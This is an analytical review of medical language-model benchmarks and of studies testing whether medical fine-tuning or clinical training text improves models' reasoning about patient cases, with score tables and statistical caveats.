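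The press release for the published version, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, compares the best model's 44.8% on BRIDGE with a score of 92 on medical exams. The two figures seem to come from different models. The preprint gives 92 as DeepSeek-R1's exam score, but on the public leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.25 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.84. This hardly affects the comparison, since both models scored in the mid-forties. By April 2026 the leaderboard listed 107 models, and Google's Gemma 4 31B led with 46.7.

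It would be a mistake to conclude that models understand less than half of a clinical text. An exam score is a share of correct answers, whereas the BRIDGE score averages three different measures:

- **Accuracy**, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, is the share of labels that are right.
- **F1**, for extracting items from a text, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's items that are correct and *R* is the share of the correct items that it found.
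- **ROUGE**, for free text, measures how many words and phrases the model's text shares with a reference text.

A model can give a patient excellent advice and get a low ROUGE score because the original doctor used different words. Nobody could expect to score 100 on such a task. Gemma 4 31B scored 93.0 on choosing a diagnosis from hospital records, 18.2 on summarising hospital stays and zero on one set of codes for Spanish cancer cases. Its average of 46.7 indicates little about its performance on any of these tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that mixing the measures makes the average inconsistent, and that they have no human scores for comparison.

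Some scores were also low because the models misinterpreted the task. With five worked examples in the prompt, the best average rose to 55.5, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Gemma 4 31B went from 8.4 to 71.4 on NUBES, a task about phrases that express negation or doubt in Spanish medical texts. Five examples are too few to teach a model Spanish or medicine, so the gain came from showing it which phrases the annotators wanted and how to write them down.

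Asking models to reason step by step, by contrast, usually lowered the score. Only two of the first 52 models improved, and GPT-4o's score fell from 44.2 to 40.7. The same tendency appeared across 95 models, according to the announcement of a talk at AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association. Wu and colleagues suggest that models lack the medical knowledge to get several steps right and are more likely to invent facts as they reason.

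The scores on individual tasks suggest a different explanation, at least for GPT-4o. It lost about one point on average on the 35 tasks that mainly involve choosing a label, and about five on the 52 that involve extracting or writing text. Missing medical knowledge should have affected diagnosis too, but its score for diagnosing hospital patients fell only from 92.5 to 92.1. Perhaps a model that has just written out its reasoning is worse at producing a long list in exactly the required format. The finding also applies only to telling a model in the prompt to write out its reasoning, not to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which was one of the two best models in the preprint.

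BRIDGE shows that models do badly at some routine work with clinical text, especially assigning codes. It can't isolate the effect of text length, because the tasks with long notes also involve different questions from the tasks with only a pair of sentences.

### The same question with more text

LongHealth better isolates the effect of extra text. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the benchmark as 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 invented patients, each with 5,090 to 6,754 words of documents. In the first of its three tasks, the model must answer from the patient's documents. The researchers shuffle the documents and ask each question five times so that the result doesn't depend on where the answer is. The second task adds documents from unrelated patients. The needed information is still there, so a lower score than on the first task must come from the extra text. In the third task, the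 patient's own documents are missing, and the correct response is that the question can't be answered.

LongHealth is also one of six tasks in CLUE, a benchmark for clinical language. Models from 2024 often had context windows too small for such documents, and *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) notes that this limited how many models researchers could test on LongHealth and two other tasks. The documents are short by today's standards, roughly a third the length of the average pregnancy record. They are also fictional, so they may lack the clutter of a real file. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) did not use LongHealth for this reason and instead chose questions that experts had written about real records.

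ObGynLongBench uses real records and varies how much of them a model sees while keeping the question the same. Xiang and colleagues wrote rules based on textbooks and guidelines, and AI agents matched these rules to 1,500 points in 976 pregnancies when a doctor had to make a decision. Each point became a multiple-choice question, which 17 models answered with only the key evidence, with all the records from the same day, and with the full history up to that point. Three trainee doctors checked 100 questions and, by majority vote, judged the official answer correct in 96.

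| Model | Key evidence only | Same-day records | Full history | Drop from key evidence to full history, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 14.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.2% | 60.6% | 60.7% | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% | 15.7 |
| Hulu-Med (medical) | 74.9% | 55.8% | 53.9% | 21.0 |
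| HealthGPT-Pro 8B (medical) | 73.5% | 58.1% | 61.3% | 12.2 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 22.7 |

All 17 models scored lower with the full history than with the key evidence, by 14.5 points on average. The margin of error for each score is only two to three points, so this is the best evidence for the third claim. But the four commercial models were all their makers' smaller, faster versions, and Xiang and colleagues switched off optional reasoning in the open and medical models because it often overflowed the context window. The largest models of 2026 might lose much less. No doctors answered the questions, so we don't know how many points a person would lose with the full history.

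Gemini 3 Flash got 21% of the questions wrong when given only the key evidence and 31% when given the full history. About two-thirds of its errors therefore have nothing to do with length and would remain even if it read the record perfectly.

Length alone doesn't explain the whole drop. The key evidence is short, but it also gives the model a strong hint, because someone has already decided which facts matter. One topic in the benchmark is a liver disorder of pregnancy that causes itching. To decide when such a patient should deliver, a doctor combines the itching, the bile acid level, the liver enzymes and the week of pregnancy. A model that receives only those facts doesn't have to work out what to look for.

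Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full history than with the same-day records, even though the history is much longer, because the older entries contained facts they needed. The exceptions were three medical models, Hulu-Med, MedGemma 1.5 and Lingshu. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to context windows under 256,000 tokens. But two general-purpose models with windows of about 131,000 tokens, Phi-4-mini and the smallest Gemma 4, also did better with the full history, so window size can't be the whole explanation.

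Accuracy also fell as the histories got longer, and it was lower on questions that depended on events spread over time. Given the full history, the models averaged 61% on questions with a single, plainly visible finding and 54% on those that required connecting records from different dates. Like the Finnish comparison, these comparisons are weaker because they involve different questions. Questions about events spread over time may simply be harder, and Xiang and colleagues don't give separate scores on them for models shown only the key evidence.

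The researchers checked whether mistakes cluster in the same patients, using 240 patients with two decisions each. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the second decision right in 61.4% of patients after getting the first right, compared with 48.8% after getting the first wrong. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were almost identical, at 67.3% and 66.7%. With so few patients, even Haiku's difference could be due to chance. If it is real, Haiku would get more whole cases right than expected from its accuracy on single questions, but its mistakes would be more concentrated in certain patients.

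### Where the fact is and who finds it

A model's accuracy may also depend on where a fact appears in the record. Language models often use information in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information near the beginning or end, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle". *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* tested six models for this weakness in medical records, using 2,196 instruction-response pairs. Accuracy was highest (59.5%) when the answer lay 20–30% of the way through the record and lowest (37.6%) when it lay 70–80% of the way through.

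That isn't quite the expected pattern, since neither the best nor the worst tenth of the record is at an end or in the exact middle. The confidence intervals are also wide, from 46% to 71% for the best tenth and from 23% to 53% for the worst. Picking the highest and lowest of ten uncertain numbers will produce a gap even if position makes no difference. Each tenth is also tested with different instructions, which may vary in difficulty. Moving the same fact around the same record, as LongHealth does by shuffling documents, is a better way to measure the effect of position.

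If the main difficulty is finding the relevant facts, a model should do better when it can search. Xiang and colleagues tested this with three Qwen3.5 models, which averaged 59.6% when they read the full history and about 75% when given the key evidence. In the simplest version of the test, search software gave the models only the ten passages most similar to the question. This cut the text from about 31,000 tokens to 4,300, but accuracy hardly changed, at 58.9%. Either the length itself did little harm, or the search missed enough useful evidence to cancel the benefit of a shorter text.

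A second version let the model run its own searches, read the results and search again, for up to 20 rounds. Accuracy rose to 64.2%, recovering a little under a third of the loss. The gain was largest on questions that required connecting different dates. The model processed slightly more text in total than when it read the whole history, so the gain did not come from reading less. Summarising the record week by week didn't help, and accuracy on the spread-out questions fell by almost five points, probably because the summaries dropped details that became important later.

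Smaller models seem to benefit from a good selection of the patient's history even when they can't search it themselves. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) turned the hospital histories of 100 patients into conversations averaging about 74,500 tokens. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) used these to compare the full history with selections of at most 7,000 tokens in four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models generally answered more accurately when they received relevant episodes from the history, even if the evidence dated from long before the question. But better accuracy on answerable questions did not reliably carry over to recognising when the record held no answer.

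## Specialised models against general-purpose models

The fourth claim is that medical training doesn't correct a model's weakness on clinical cases. Testing it requires pairs of models that differ only in that training. The open-book exam compared models of different origins and sizes, so the medical models' low scores don't isolate the effect of medical training.

### What makes a comparison fair

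In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared each medical model with its own base model. They chose the prompt separately for each model and counted a difference as a tie if chance could explain it. None of the nine papers that introduced these medical models reported a test of statistical significance.

To measure the effect of medical training, a medical model should be compared with the model it was made from, because general-purpose models improve quickly. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 347 multiple-choice questions about cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Med42-70B, a medical model made from Llama 2, scored 56.5%. The chat version of Llama 2 of the same size scored 43.5%, so medical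 training may have added 13 points. But Llama 3 8B, a newer general-purpose model about a ninth of the size, scored 64.3%. That result matters to a hospital choosing between Med42 and Llama 3, but it doesn't show that medical training is useless.

Researchers still favour general-purpose models on the basis of mismatched comparisons. *MedTextWeaver* (2026) left medical models out of a test of systems available in July 2026, partly because GPT-4 had beaten Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B, two small models made from general-purpose models of 2023. *MILM* (2026) chose Qwen3-4B over MedGemma 4B after MedGemma did worse on all eight measures. The choice was reasonable for the project, but Qwen3 isn't MedGemma's base model, and software couldn't read many of MedGemma's answers.

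The prompt can also change which model does better. For each model, Jeong and colleagues tried up to 11 layouts with ten sets of worked examples and kept the combination that scored highest on separate practice questions. On one test, the best layout for the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B put the word "Question" between asterisks, followed by an equals sign, while the best layout for its base model used hash signs and a colon. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, the medical model won 54.5% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. When each model used the prompt chosen for it, the medical model won none and lost 36.4%.

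To identify ties, Jeong and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models on 10,000 random resamples of the test questions. A medical model won only if the middle 95% of those differences lay above zero. A tie therefore means only that the test couldn't show which model was better. If the study had used the same prompt for both models and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss, the medical models' share of wins would have risen from 28% to 60% on clinical notes and from 9% to 74% on medical knowledge.

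### Medical models of 2023 and 2024

Under these rules, ten medical models lost to their base models more often than they won, or at best did about as well.

| Questions | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
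| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Some of the wins and losses on clinical notes have little to do with medicine. Without examples, the medical models won 21 of 75 comparisons. Two models made from Llama 2 70B account for 13 of those wins. Their base model had no training in following instructions, so it may have failed to reply properly. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost all eight of its comparisons, largely because it refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to pick one answer letter, the medical models won 34.7% of the comparisons without examples and lost 28.0%. With three examples, they still lost more often than they won. The study is good evidence that these models were no better than their base models at reading notes, but weaker evidence that they were worse.

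The study also provides little evidence about case analysis. Its tasks included deciding what an abbreviation stands for, whether a note shows that the patient has diabetes, and whether one sentence follows from another. In the comparisons with three examples, two of the three tasks were about abbreviations. The longest full notes had about 3,000 tokens, because many of the models couldn't process more.

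Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each task. The medical models now won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, though their average lead was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. The small advantage that earlier medical training had given these models on knowledge questions did not carry over to clinical notes.

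Dorfner and colleagues tested published cases directly, adding 140 questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal.

| Medical model | General-purpose model | *New England Journal* cases | *JAMA* cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30.0% against 64.3% | 17.9% against 57.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 74.1% against 74.6% | 66.4% against 65.0% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 37.2% against 46.4% | 27.9% against 52.1% |
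| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 46.7% against 46.4% | 53.6% against 52.1% |
| Med42-70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 56.5% against 43.5% | 52.9% against 45.7% |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 38.9% against 43.5% | 49.3% against 45.7% |

The 34-point deficit of OpenBioLLM-8B is the most striking result, but the pair isn't properly matched. According to Jeong and colleagues, its base model was the plain Llama 3 8B, without the instruction training of the version in the table. They also list an earlier version of Mistral 7B as BioMistral's base. The two medical models with the largest deficits were therefore compared with models that had advantages over their actual base models. For OpenBioLLM-70B, both studies name the same base model, and the medical model and its base performed about equally on cases.

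Some models probably also scored lower because they did not answer in the required form. Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on the *New England Journal* cases and PMC-Llama-7B scored 2.3%, far below the score expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions.

On LongHealth, the test with fictional patient files, OpenBioLLM-70B found answers in the documents almost as well as its base model (80.2% against 81.7%), and the gap stayed small when Dorfner and colleagues added other patients' documents. But when the file didn't contain the answer, it correctly indicated this only 62.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the base model. Medical training had apparently made the model more likely to invent missing facts.

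### Newer medical models

*Medmarks*, from May 2026, reports better results for newer medical models. It covers 61 models on 30 benchmarks, 19 with answers that software can check and 11 with open answers that other language models grade. It ranks models by win rate. On a single benchmark, this is

win rate = (models beaten + ½ × models tied) / number of other models.

The overall win rate averages these results, giving somewhat more weight to benchmarks with more questions. MedGemma 27B's 0.502 means it outscored about half of the other models on a typical benchmark. The figure doesn't measure how many questions it answered correctly or how often it beat its own base model. The table gives win rates on the checkable benchmarks and the hours each model needed to complete them on one type of graphics processor.

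| Medical model | Base model | Win rate, medical | Win rate, base | Processor hours, medical | Processor hours, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 | 25 | 3 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.376 | 0.321 | 17 | 3 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 | 40 | 6 |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 | 69 | 17 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 | 47 | 6 |
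| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 | 241 | 403 |

Five of the six medical models did better than their base models, but the leads are modest. MedGemma 27B's lead of 0.041 amounts to about three places among some 70 competitors. AntAngelMed's lead over Ling Flash is uncertain, because a shorter table in the article puts them almost level, at 0.489 and 0.487. That table also gives Baichuan-M2 0.558. The full ranking agrees with the article's text, so the shorter table may contain figures from an earlier run.

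Some of the medical models' gains over their base models may have come from learning to reason at length rather than from learning medicine. All five models that beat their base models used about four to nine times as many processor hours. The models in each pair are the same size, so most of the extra time probably went into writing longer answers, including more reasoning. *Medmarks* warns that Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base is not. Baichuan-M3's base was already a reasoning model, and in that pair medical training brought no gain on checkable tasks. The processor hours are only a rough guide, because the researchers didn't optimise the software settings for every model.

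Baichuan-M3 had a higher win rate than its base model on the open tasks (0.568 against 0.516). Both models reason at length, so this is better evidence that medical training itself helps. But *Medmarks* ran only 12 models on the open tasks, so the lead equals little more than half a place in the ranking. *Medmarks* also used the same prompt for all models on each benchmark and didn't test the differences in win rate for significance, so it followed only one of Jeong and colleagues' three rules.

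For one pair of models, MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B, the specialised model's exam gain is clearly not due to chance. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) gave both models all 1,273 MedQA test questions three times, with the same prompt. Scored on its most frequent answer to each question, MedGemma got 53.3% right and Gemma 46.4%. Fine-tuning can also improve a larger general-purpose model. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), it raised Qwen3-14B's average on a set of medical benchmarks from 74.7% to 81.0%.

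Shuffling the answer options can produce differences as large as these. *Medmarks* ran most multiple-choice tests once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. Scores varied more between runs for small models, and many medical models are small. Even Grok 4's best and worst runs on the 100 questions of M-ARC were 11 points apart with shuffling, but only two points apart without it. A lead of a few points on one small test, with the options in a single order, is therefore weak evidence that either specialised or general-purpose models are better.

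LongHealth is now one of the easier tests in *Medmarks*, where models averaged 82.9% and 80.2% on its two versions. The large open models reached 87%, while models with under 7 billion parameters scored 57% to 70%. On documents this long, a model's size seems to matter more than medical training.

### One training recipe on six base models

*MeditronFO* (2026) fine-tuned six general-purpose models on the same medical data and found that the benefit depended on the base model. Average scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks rose by 5.3 points for Apertus-70B, 4.9 for OLMo-2-32B and 3.3 for Apertus-8B. The other three models, including Gemma 3 27B, changed by less than a point, which could be due to chance.

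All six models improved on HealthBench, which grades answers in health conversations against rubrics written by doctors. Apertus-70B rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but part of the gain came from longer answers. Adjusted for length, its scores were 35.7% and 40.3%, a gain less than half as large. The adjusted gains remained statistically significant for four of the six. The effect of length is a reason for caution about Baichuan-M3's lead on open tasks, some of which use the same kind of rubric.

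The training also lowered four of the six models' scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 17.6 to 31.4 points. This supports the more cautious reading of the open-book exam, in which medical models often failed by replying in the wrong form. *Medmarks* found another possible loss in Baichuan-M3, which no longer seemed to use a calculator or run code when researchers made these tools available for medical calculations.

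### Knowledge and reasoning scored separately

A medical model can beat its base model on average and still have the same gap between its scores on knowledge questions and on clinical cases. To close the gap, training has to improve reasoning about patients more than it improves recall. *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately, so its results can be used to check this. The benchmark draws on hospital records and scenarios written by experts, mostly in Chinese, and most questions require an open answer. Its medical reasoning questions cover diagnosing from symptoms, planning treatment and judging whether it worked, along with some questions about research. GPT-4o graded these answers from 0 to 5, and the score is the share that received at least 4.

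| Model | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 84.2% | 63.4% | −20.8 |
| o1-preview | General-purpose | 65.3% | 62.8% | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 61.2% | 55.2% | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General-purpose | 55.6% | 50.8% | −4.7 |
| Baichuan-M1 | Medical | 70.7% | 62.1% | −8.6 |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | Medical | 62.9% | 55.2% | −7.7 |
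| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | Medical | 53.4% | 56.9% | +3.4 |
| DISC-MedLLM | Medical | 7.1% | 7.5% | +0.4 |

The four medical models in the study scored on average 3.1 points lower on reasoning than on knowledge, a smaller gap than the 7.5 points for the nine general-purpose models. DISC-MedLLM, which also did badly on the open-book exam, failed at both reasoning and knowledge.

Only one pair in the table shows how medical training changed the gap between knowledge and reasoning scores. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, which was made from Qwen2.5-72B, scored two points lower than that model on knowledge but six points higher on reasoning. Its training on worked solutions could well explain this. The differences are small, though. The test had 677 questions in five categories, and a category with 135 questions would have a margin of error of about eight points on each score. Doctors who checked a sample of the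 benchmark also found only 86% of the entries factually correct, so a model could lose marks for correct answers.

The same pair showed a larger gain on the difficult multiple-choice questions in *HealMed* (2026), where HuatuoGPT-o1-72B averaged 61.3% across languages and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 47.3%. This gain may come from learning to reason at length rather than from medical training. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, rose from 37.8% to 58.1% when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode, so learning to reason at length can improve scores at least as much without special medical training.

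The gain from medical training is smaller on real cases. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,089 published case reports into conversations that reveal the findings and images step by step. Two language models scored each diagnosis from 0 to 2. MedGemma averaged 0.485 against its base model's 0.435 at 4 billion parameters, and 0.606 against 0.591 at 27 billion. The larger MedGemma got 6.6% of the diagnoses completely right and its base model 5.8%, a difference of about nine cases. GPT-5, a much stronger general-purpose model, got 33.9% completely right, a far larger improvement than medical training produced.

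In the same study, reasoning modes didn't reliably help. The largest Qwen3-VL model, which processes text and images, scored 0.718 without its reasoning mode and 0.657 with it. Longer reasoning may therefore explain gains on exams but not bring the same gains on difficult illustrated cases.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that models do much worse on MR-Bench, a set of clinical decisions taken from hospital data, than on exams. Even advanced general-purpose models show this gap, not only medical ones. Medical training clearly raises some models' exam scores, but it brought only small gains on the published case reports, so the fourth claim still has some support.

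### Stronger base models and training on reasoning

Newer medical models compare better with their base models than those of 2023 and 2024 did, even though base models have become stronger, which leaves medical training less to add. Jeong and colleagues already saw signs of this effect when, after fine-tuning, medical models made from Llama 3 tended to beat their base models less often than those made from Llama 2.

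Training has also changed. Most of the models Jeong and colleagues tested had learned mainly from published medical text. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* lists 20 medical systems whose developers used reinforcement learning, often after supervised fine-tuning. The developers of AlphaMed found that rewarding correct answers to multiple-choice questions was enough to produce step-by-step medical reasoning without worked examples. Other developers also reward safe or coherent answers, or train the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

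Reinforcement learning gives a model practice in using information it has learned, whereas continued pretraining mainly trains it to predict more medical text. That could explain why newer models improve even when their base models already contain most of the facts. But developers of general-purpose models also use reinforcement learning, which is why Baichuan-M3 started from a base that could already reason at length. None of these comparisons separated the benefit of medical content from that of practice in reasoning. To do so, a developer would have to train two copies of one base model in the same way, one on medical questions and the other on an equal number of questions from other subjects.

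## Whether missing clinical cases in the training data explain the gap

Comparing a medical model with its base model shows whether medical training helps, but not which kind of text helps. It therefore can't test the fifth claim, that a shortage of real cases explains the gap. Testing that claim requires experiments that change only the training text, because a language model may not learn the way medical students do, with facts from books first and practice using them on the wards afterward.

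### What medical models learned from

The survey by Li and colleagues lists the texts that developers have used to train medical language models. Meditron, a model from 2023, was trained on 48.1 billion tokens, mostly from research articles and guidelines. ClinicalBERT was trained on MIMIC-III, which holds just over 53,000 records. GatorTron was trained on much more clinical text than either. Its training data had more than 82 billion tokens, mostly from the University of Florida's notes on over 2 million patients.

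Few developers have access to anything like that. Privacy law limits what hospitals can share, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, note that the vast majority of clinical models therefore rely on two public sources, PubMed and MIMIC. MIMIC-III comes from the intensive care units of a single Boston hospital, and its successor, MIMIC-IV, adds other patients from the same hospital. A model trained on these records learns how one American hospital treats and writes about very sick people. The records include few patients like the woman with the swollen calf, whom a doctor might send home with tablets.

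Even to use MIMIC, researchers must take a training course, obtain credentials and sign an agreement that restricts passing on the patients' text. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which describes a set of invented hospital records, could therefore print only a shortened excerpt of the real note it used for comparison. The restrictions also cover anything made from the records. In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) built a training set from MIMIC-IV and will release it only to people with the same credentials. Jiang and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had 180 million notes on 11.7 million patients but cannot publish any of the notes.

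Real cases are more common in training data than the fifth claim suggests. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023) reviewed more than 80 models built from medical records. Doctors also publish case reports, and PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles, held almost 99,000 openly available ones in April 2025. General-purpose models have probably trained on many of them. But most models have not trained on ordinary hospital records, with their routine illnesses and untidy notes.

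### Equal amounts of textbook and patient text

In September 2026, Fan and colleagues published the most direct test of the fifth claim. They started with two small base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so whatever the models learned about answering questions came from the experiment.

They then assembled two collections of text. The didactic one contained textbook passages, questions made from them, consumer health questions and the MedMCQA questions that don't describe a patient. The clinical one contained the MedMCQA questions that do describe a patient, plus tasks made from MIMIC-III records, such as using what staff knew at the time to predict the diagnosis, the treatment or where the patient would go next.

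Fan and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of each base model on didactic and clinical text, with clinical text making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total. Every copy received the same number of tokens and the same training settings, so a difference between the copies should come from the kind of text.

Finally, all the copies were tested on exam questions and on five hospital tasks that were also made from MIMIC-III. The table compares the copies trained on a single kind of text.

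| Test | Qwen, didactic | Qwen, clinical | Llama, didactic | Llama, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA Step 1 (basic science) | 55.7% | 55.4% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| MedQA Steps 2 and 3 (clinical) | 57.1% | 57.6% | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| MedMCQA questions with a patient | 67.2% | 71.6% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Hospital service | 59% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Primary diagnosis | 76% | 83% | 55% | 72% |
| Discharge destination | 26% | 52% | 31% | 57% |
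| Discharge medication (F1) | 16.2 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Discharge instructions (graded by a GPT model) | 2.08 | 2.53 | 1.87 | 2.45 |

Both models did better on every hospital task after training on clinical text. Some of the gains are too large to be due to chance. The accuracy scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test cases per task. With that many cases, the 26-point gain on discharge destination has a margin of error of about 13 points. Qwen's seven-point gain on diagnosis has a margin of about 11, so chance could explain it.

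On exam questions about patients, clinical text made much less difference. Adding it changed Qwen's score on MedQA Steps 2 and 3 by the equivalent of three questions out of 594 (339 versus 342 correct), while Llama gained 18 questions. On Medbullets, another clinical exam set, Qwen gained less than a point and Llama lost 1.6. If a lack of cases made models generally bad at reasoning about patients, adding cases should have helped on these questions too. The clearest exam gain was on MedMCQA, which supplied some of the clinical training questions.

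A small share of clinical text was often enough. Qwen's score on discharge destination rose from 26% to 53% when a quarter of the text was clinical, and adding more brought no further gain. For medication, the first quarter produced only about half of the total gain. Fan and colleagues conclude that developers need only a modest amount of clinical data for hospital tasks. But as the clinical share increased from zero to 100%, Llama's score on diagnosis went from 55% to 73%, 60%, 76% and then 72%. More patient records shouldn't make a model worse and then better again, so the experiment is too noisy to identify the best mixture.

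The same problem affects a finer analysis, in which Fan and colleagues sorted exam questions by how much knowledge and reasoning they require. They report that the copy trained on a mixture with three quarters clinical text did best on questions that require reasoning but little knowledge. The published percentages fit a set of only 63 such questions. If so, that copy beat the purely clinical copy by one question and the purely didactic copy by two. On questions requiring a lot of both, the clinical copy of Qwen scored 53.0% and the didactic copy 48.3%. That difference is more interesting, but it could still be chance.

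### From disease to signs and from signs to disease

Fan and colleagues also suggest that textbooks might not prepare a model for patients because a textbook usually starts with a disease and lists its signs, whereas a doctor starts with the signs and has to find the disease.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model trained on the fact that scurvy causes bleeding gums and loose teeth could then list the signs of scurvy but fail to suggest scurvy when a patient has them. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even training on the whole internet wouldn't solve this, because so many facts appear only rarely. Models they trained on text in both normal and reversed order were far better at answering reversed questions.

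Diagnosis takes more than reversing a statement about which symptoms a disease causes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a fact doesn't always produce a valid question. Many diseases cause bleeding gums, so "which disease causes bleeding gums?" has no single answer. A doctor also needs to know how common each disease is. Suppose a rash appears in 90% of patients with one disease and 30% of patients with another, but the second disease is ten times as common. Among people with the rash, those with the second disease outnumber those with the first by more than three to one (0.3 × 10 against 0.9 × 1). A textbook can state how often each disease causes a rash and how common each disease is, but a large collection of real cases also shows directly which disease is more common among patients with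 the rash.

To test the idea, Fan and colleagues gave copies of Qwen questions in both directions, about diseases that appear in both training collections. They summarised the results in an index:

direction index = (mean score from disease to signs − mean score from signs to disease) / mean of all scores.

A positive value means the model does better when it starts from the disease. The "disease to signs" side includes giving a definition as well as listing symptoms.

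| Training text | Disease to symptoms | Disease to definition | Typical symptoms to disease | Atypical symptoms to disease | Hospital record to disease | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.2 | 42.0 | 26.8 | 17.6 | 72 | +0.01 |
| Didactic | 64.7 | 48.4 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 76 | +0.09 |
| Half and half | 62.8 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 24.4 | 82 | −0.02 |
| Clinical | 57.7 | 47.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 83 | −0.09 |

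For the clinical copy, the two scores from disease to signs average 52.4. The two symptom scores average 31.7, and averaging that with the 83 for hospital records gives 57.4. Subtracting 57.4 from 52.4 gives −5.0, and dividing that by the overall mean of 54.9 gives −0.09.

The index moves in the direction Fan and colleagues predicted, but half of its "signs to disease" side is the MIMIC-III diagnosis task, which closely resembles the clinical copy's training. On the symptom lists, which are a fairer test, the clinical copy scored 4.9 points higher than the didactic copy for typical symptoms and 3.9 points higher for atypical ones. The percentages are consistent with 205 questions of each kind, so these leads amount to ten and eight questions, and either could be due to chance.

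Didactic text also improved the models in the supposedly neglected direction. It raised the score on atypical symptoms from 17.6 to 24.4, a gain more than half as large as the one from clinical text. The base model is less balanced than its index of +0.01 implies. It scored 72 on hospital records and only about 22 on symptom lists, and the average of the two happens to be close to its score in the other direction.

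### Practice on the test

The main objection to the experiment is that the clinical copies were trained on tasks like those in the hospital test. Both sets of tasks came from MIMIC-III, and Fan and colleagues used the same method to hide later information in both. The didactic copies were not trained on the hospital's notes or on anything like these tasks. Fan and colleagues also don't report whether any of the test patients appeared in the training records.

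Practice probably matters a lot for a task like predicting the discharge destination. A doctor from another country could understand what help a patient needs and still not know which of a Boston hospital's categories the staff would have chosen. But Fan and colleagues also tested the official instruction-following versions of the two base models, which the developers had trained to answer all kinds of requests. Fan and colleagues did not train these versions on MIMIC-III, but the official Qwen still scored 43% on discharge destination, compared with 26% for the didactic copy. The official Llama scored 44%, compared with 31% for its didactic copy.

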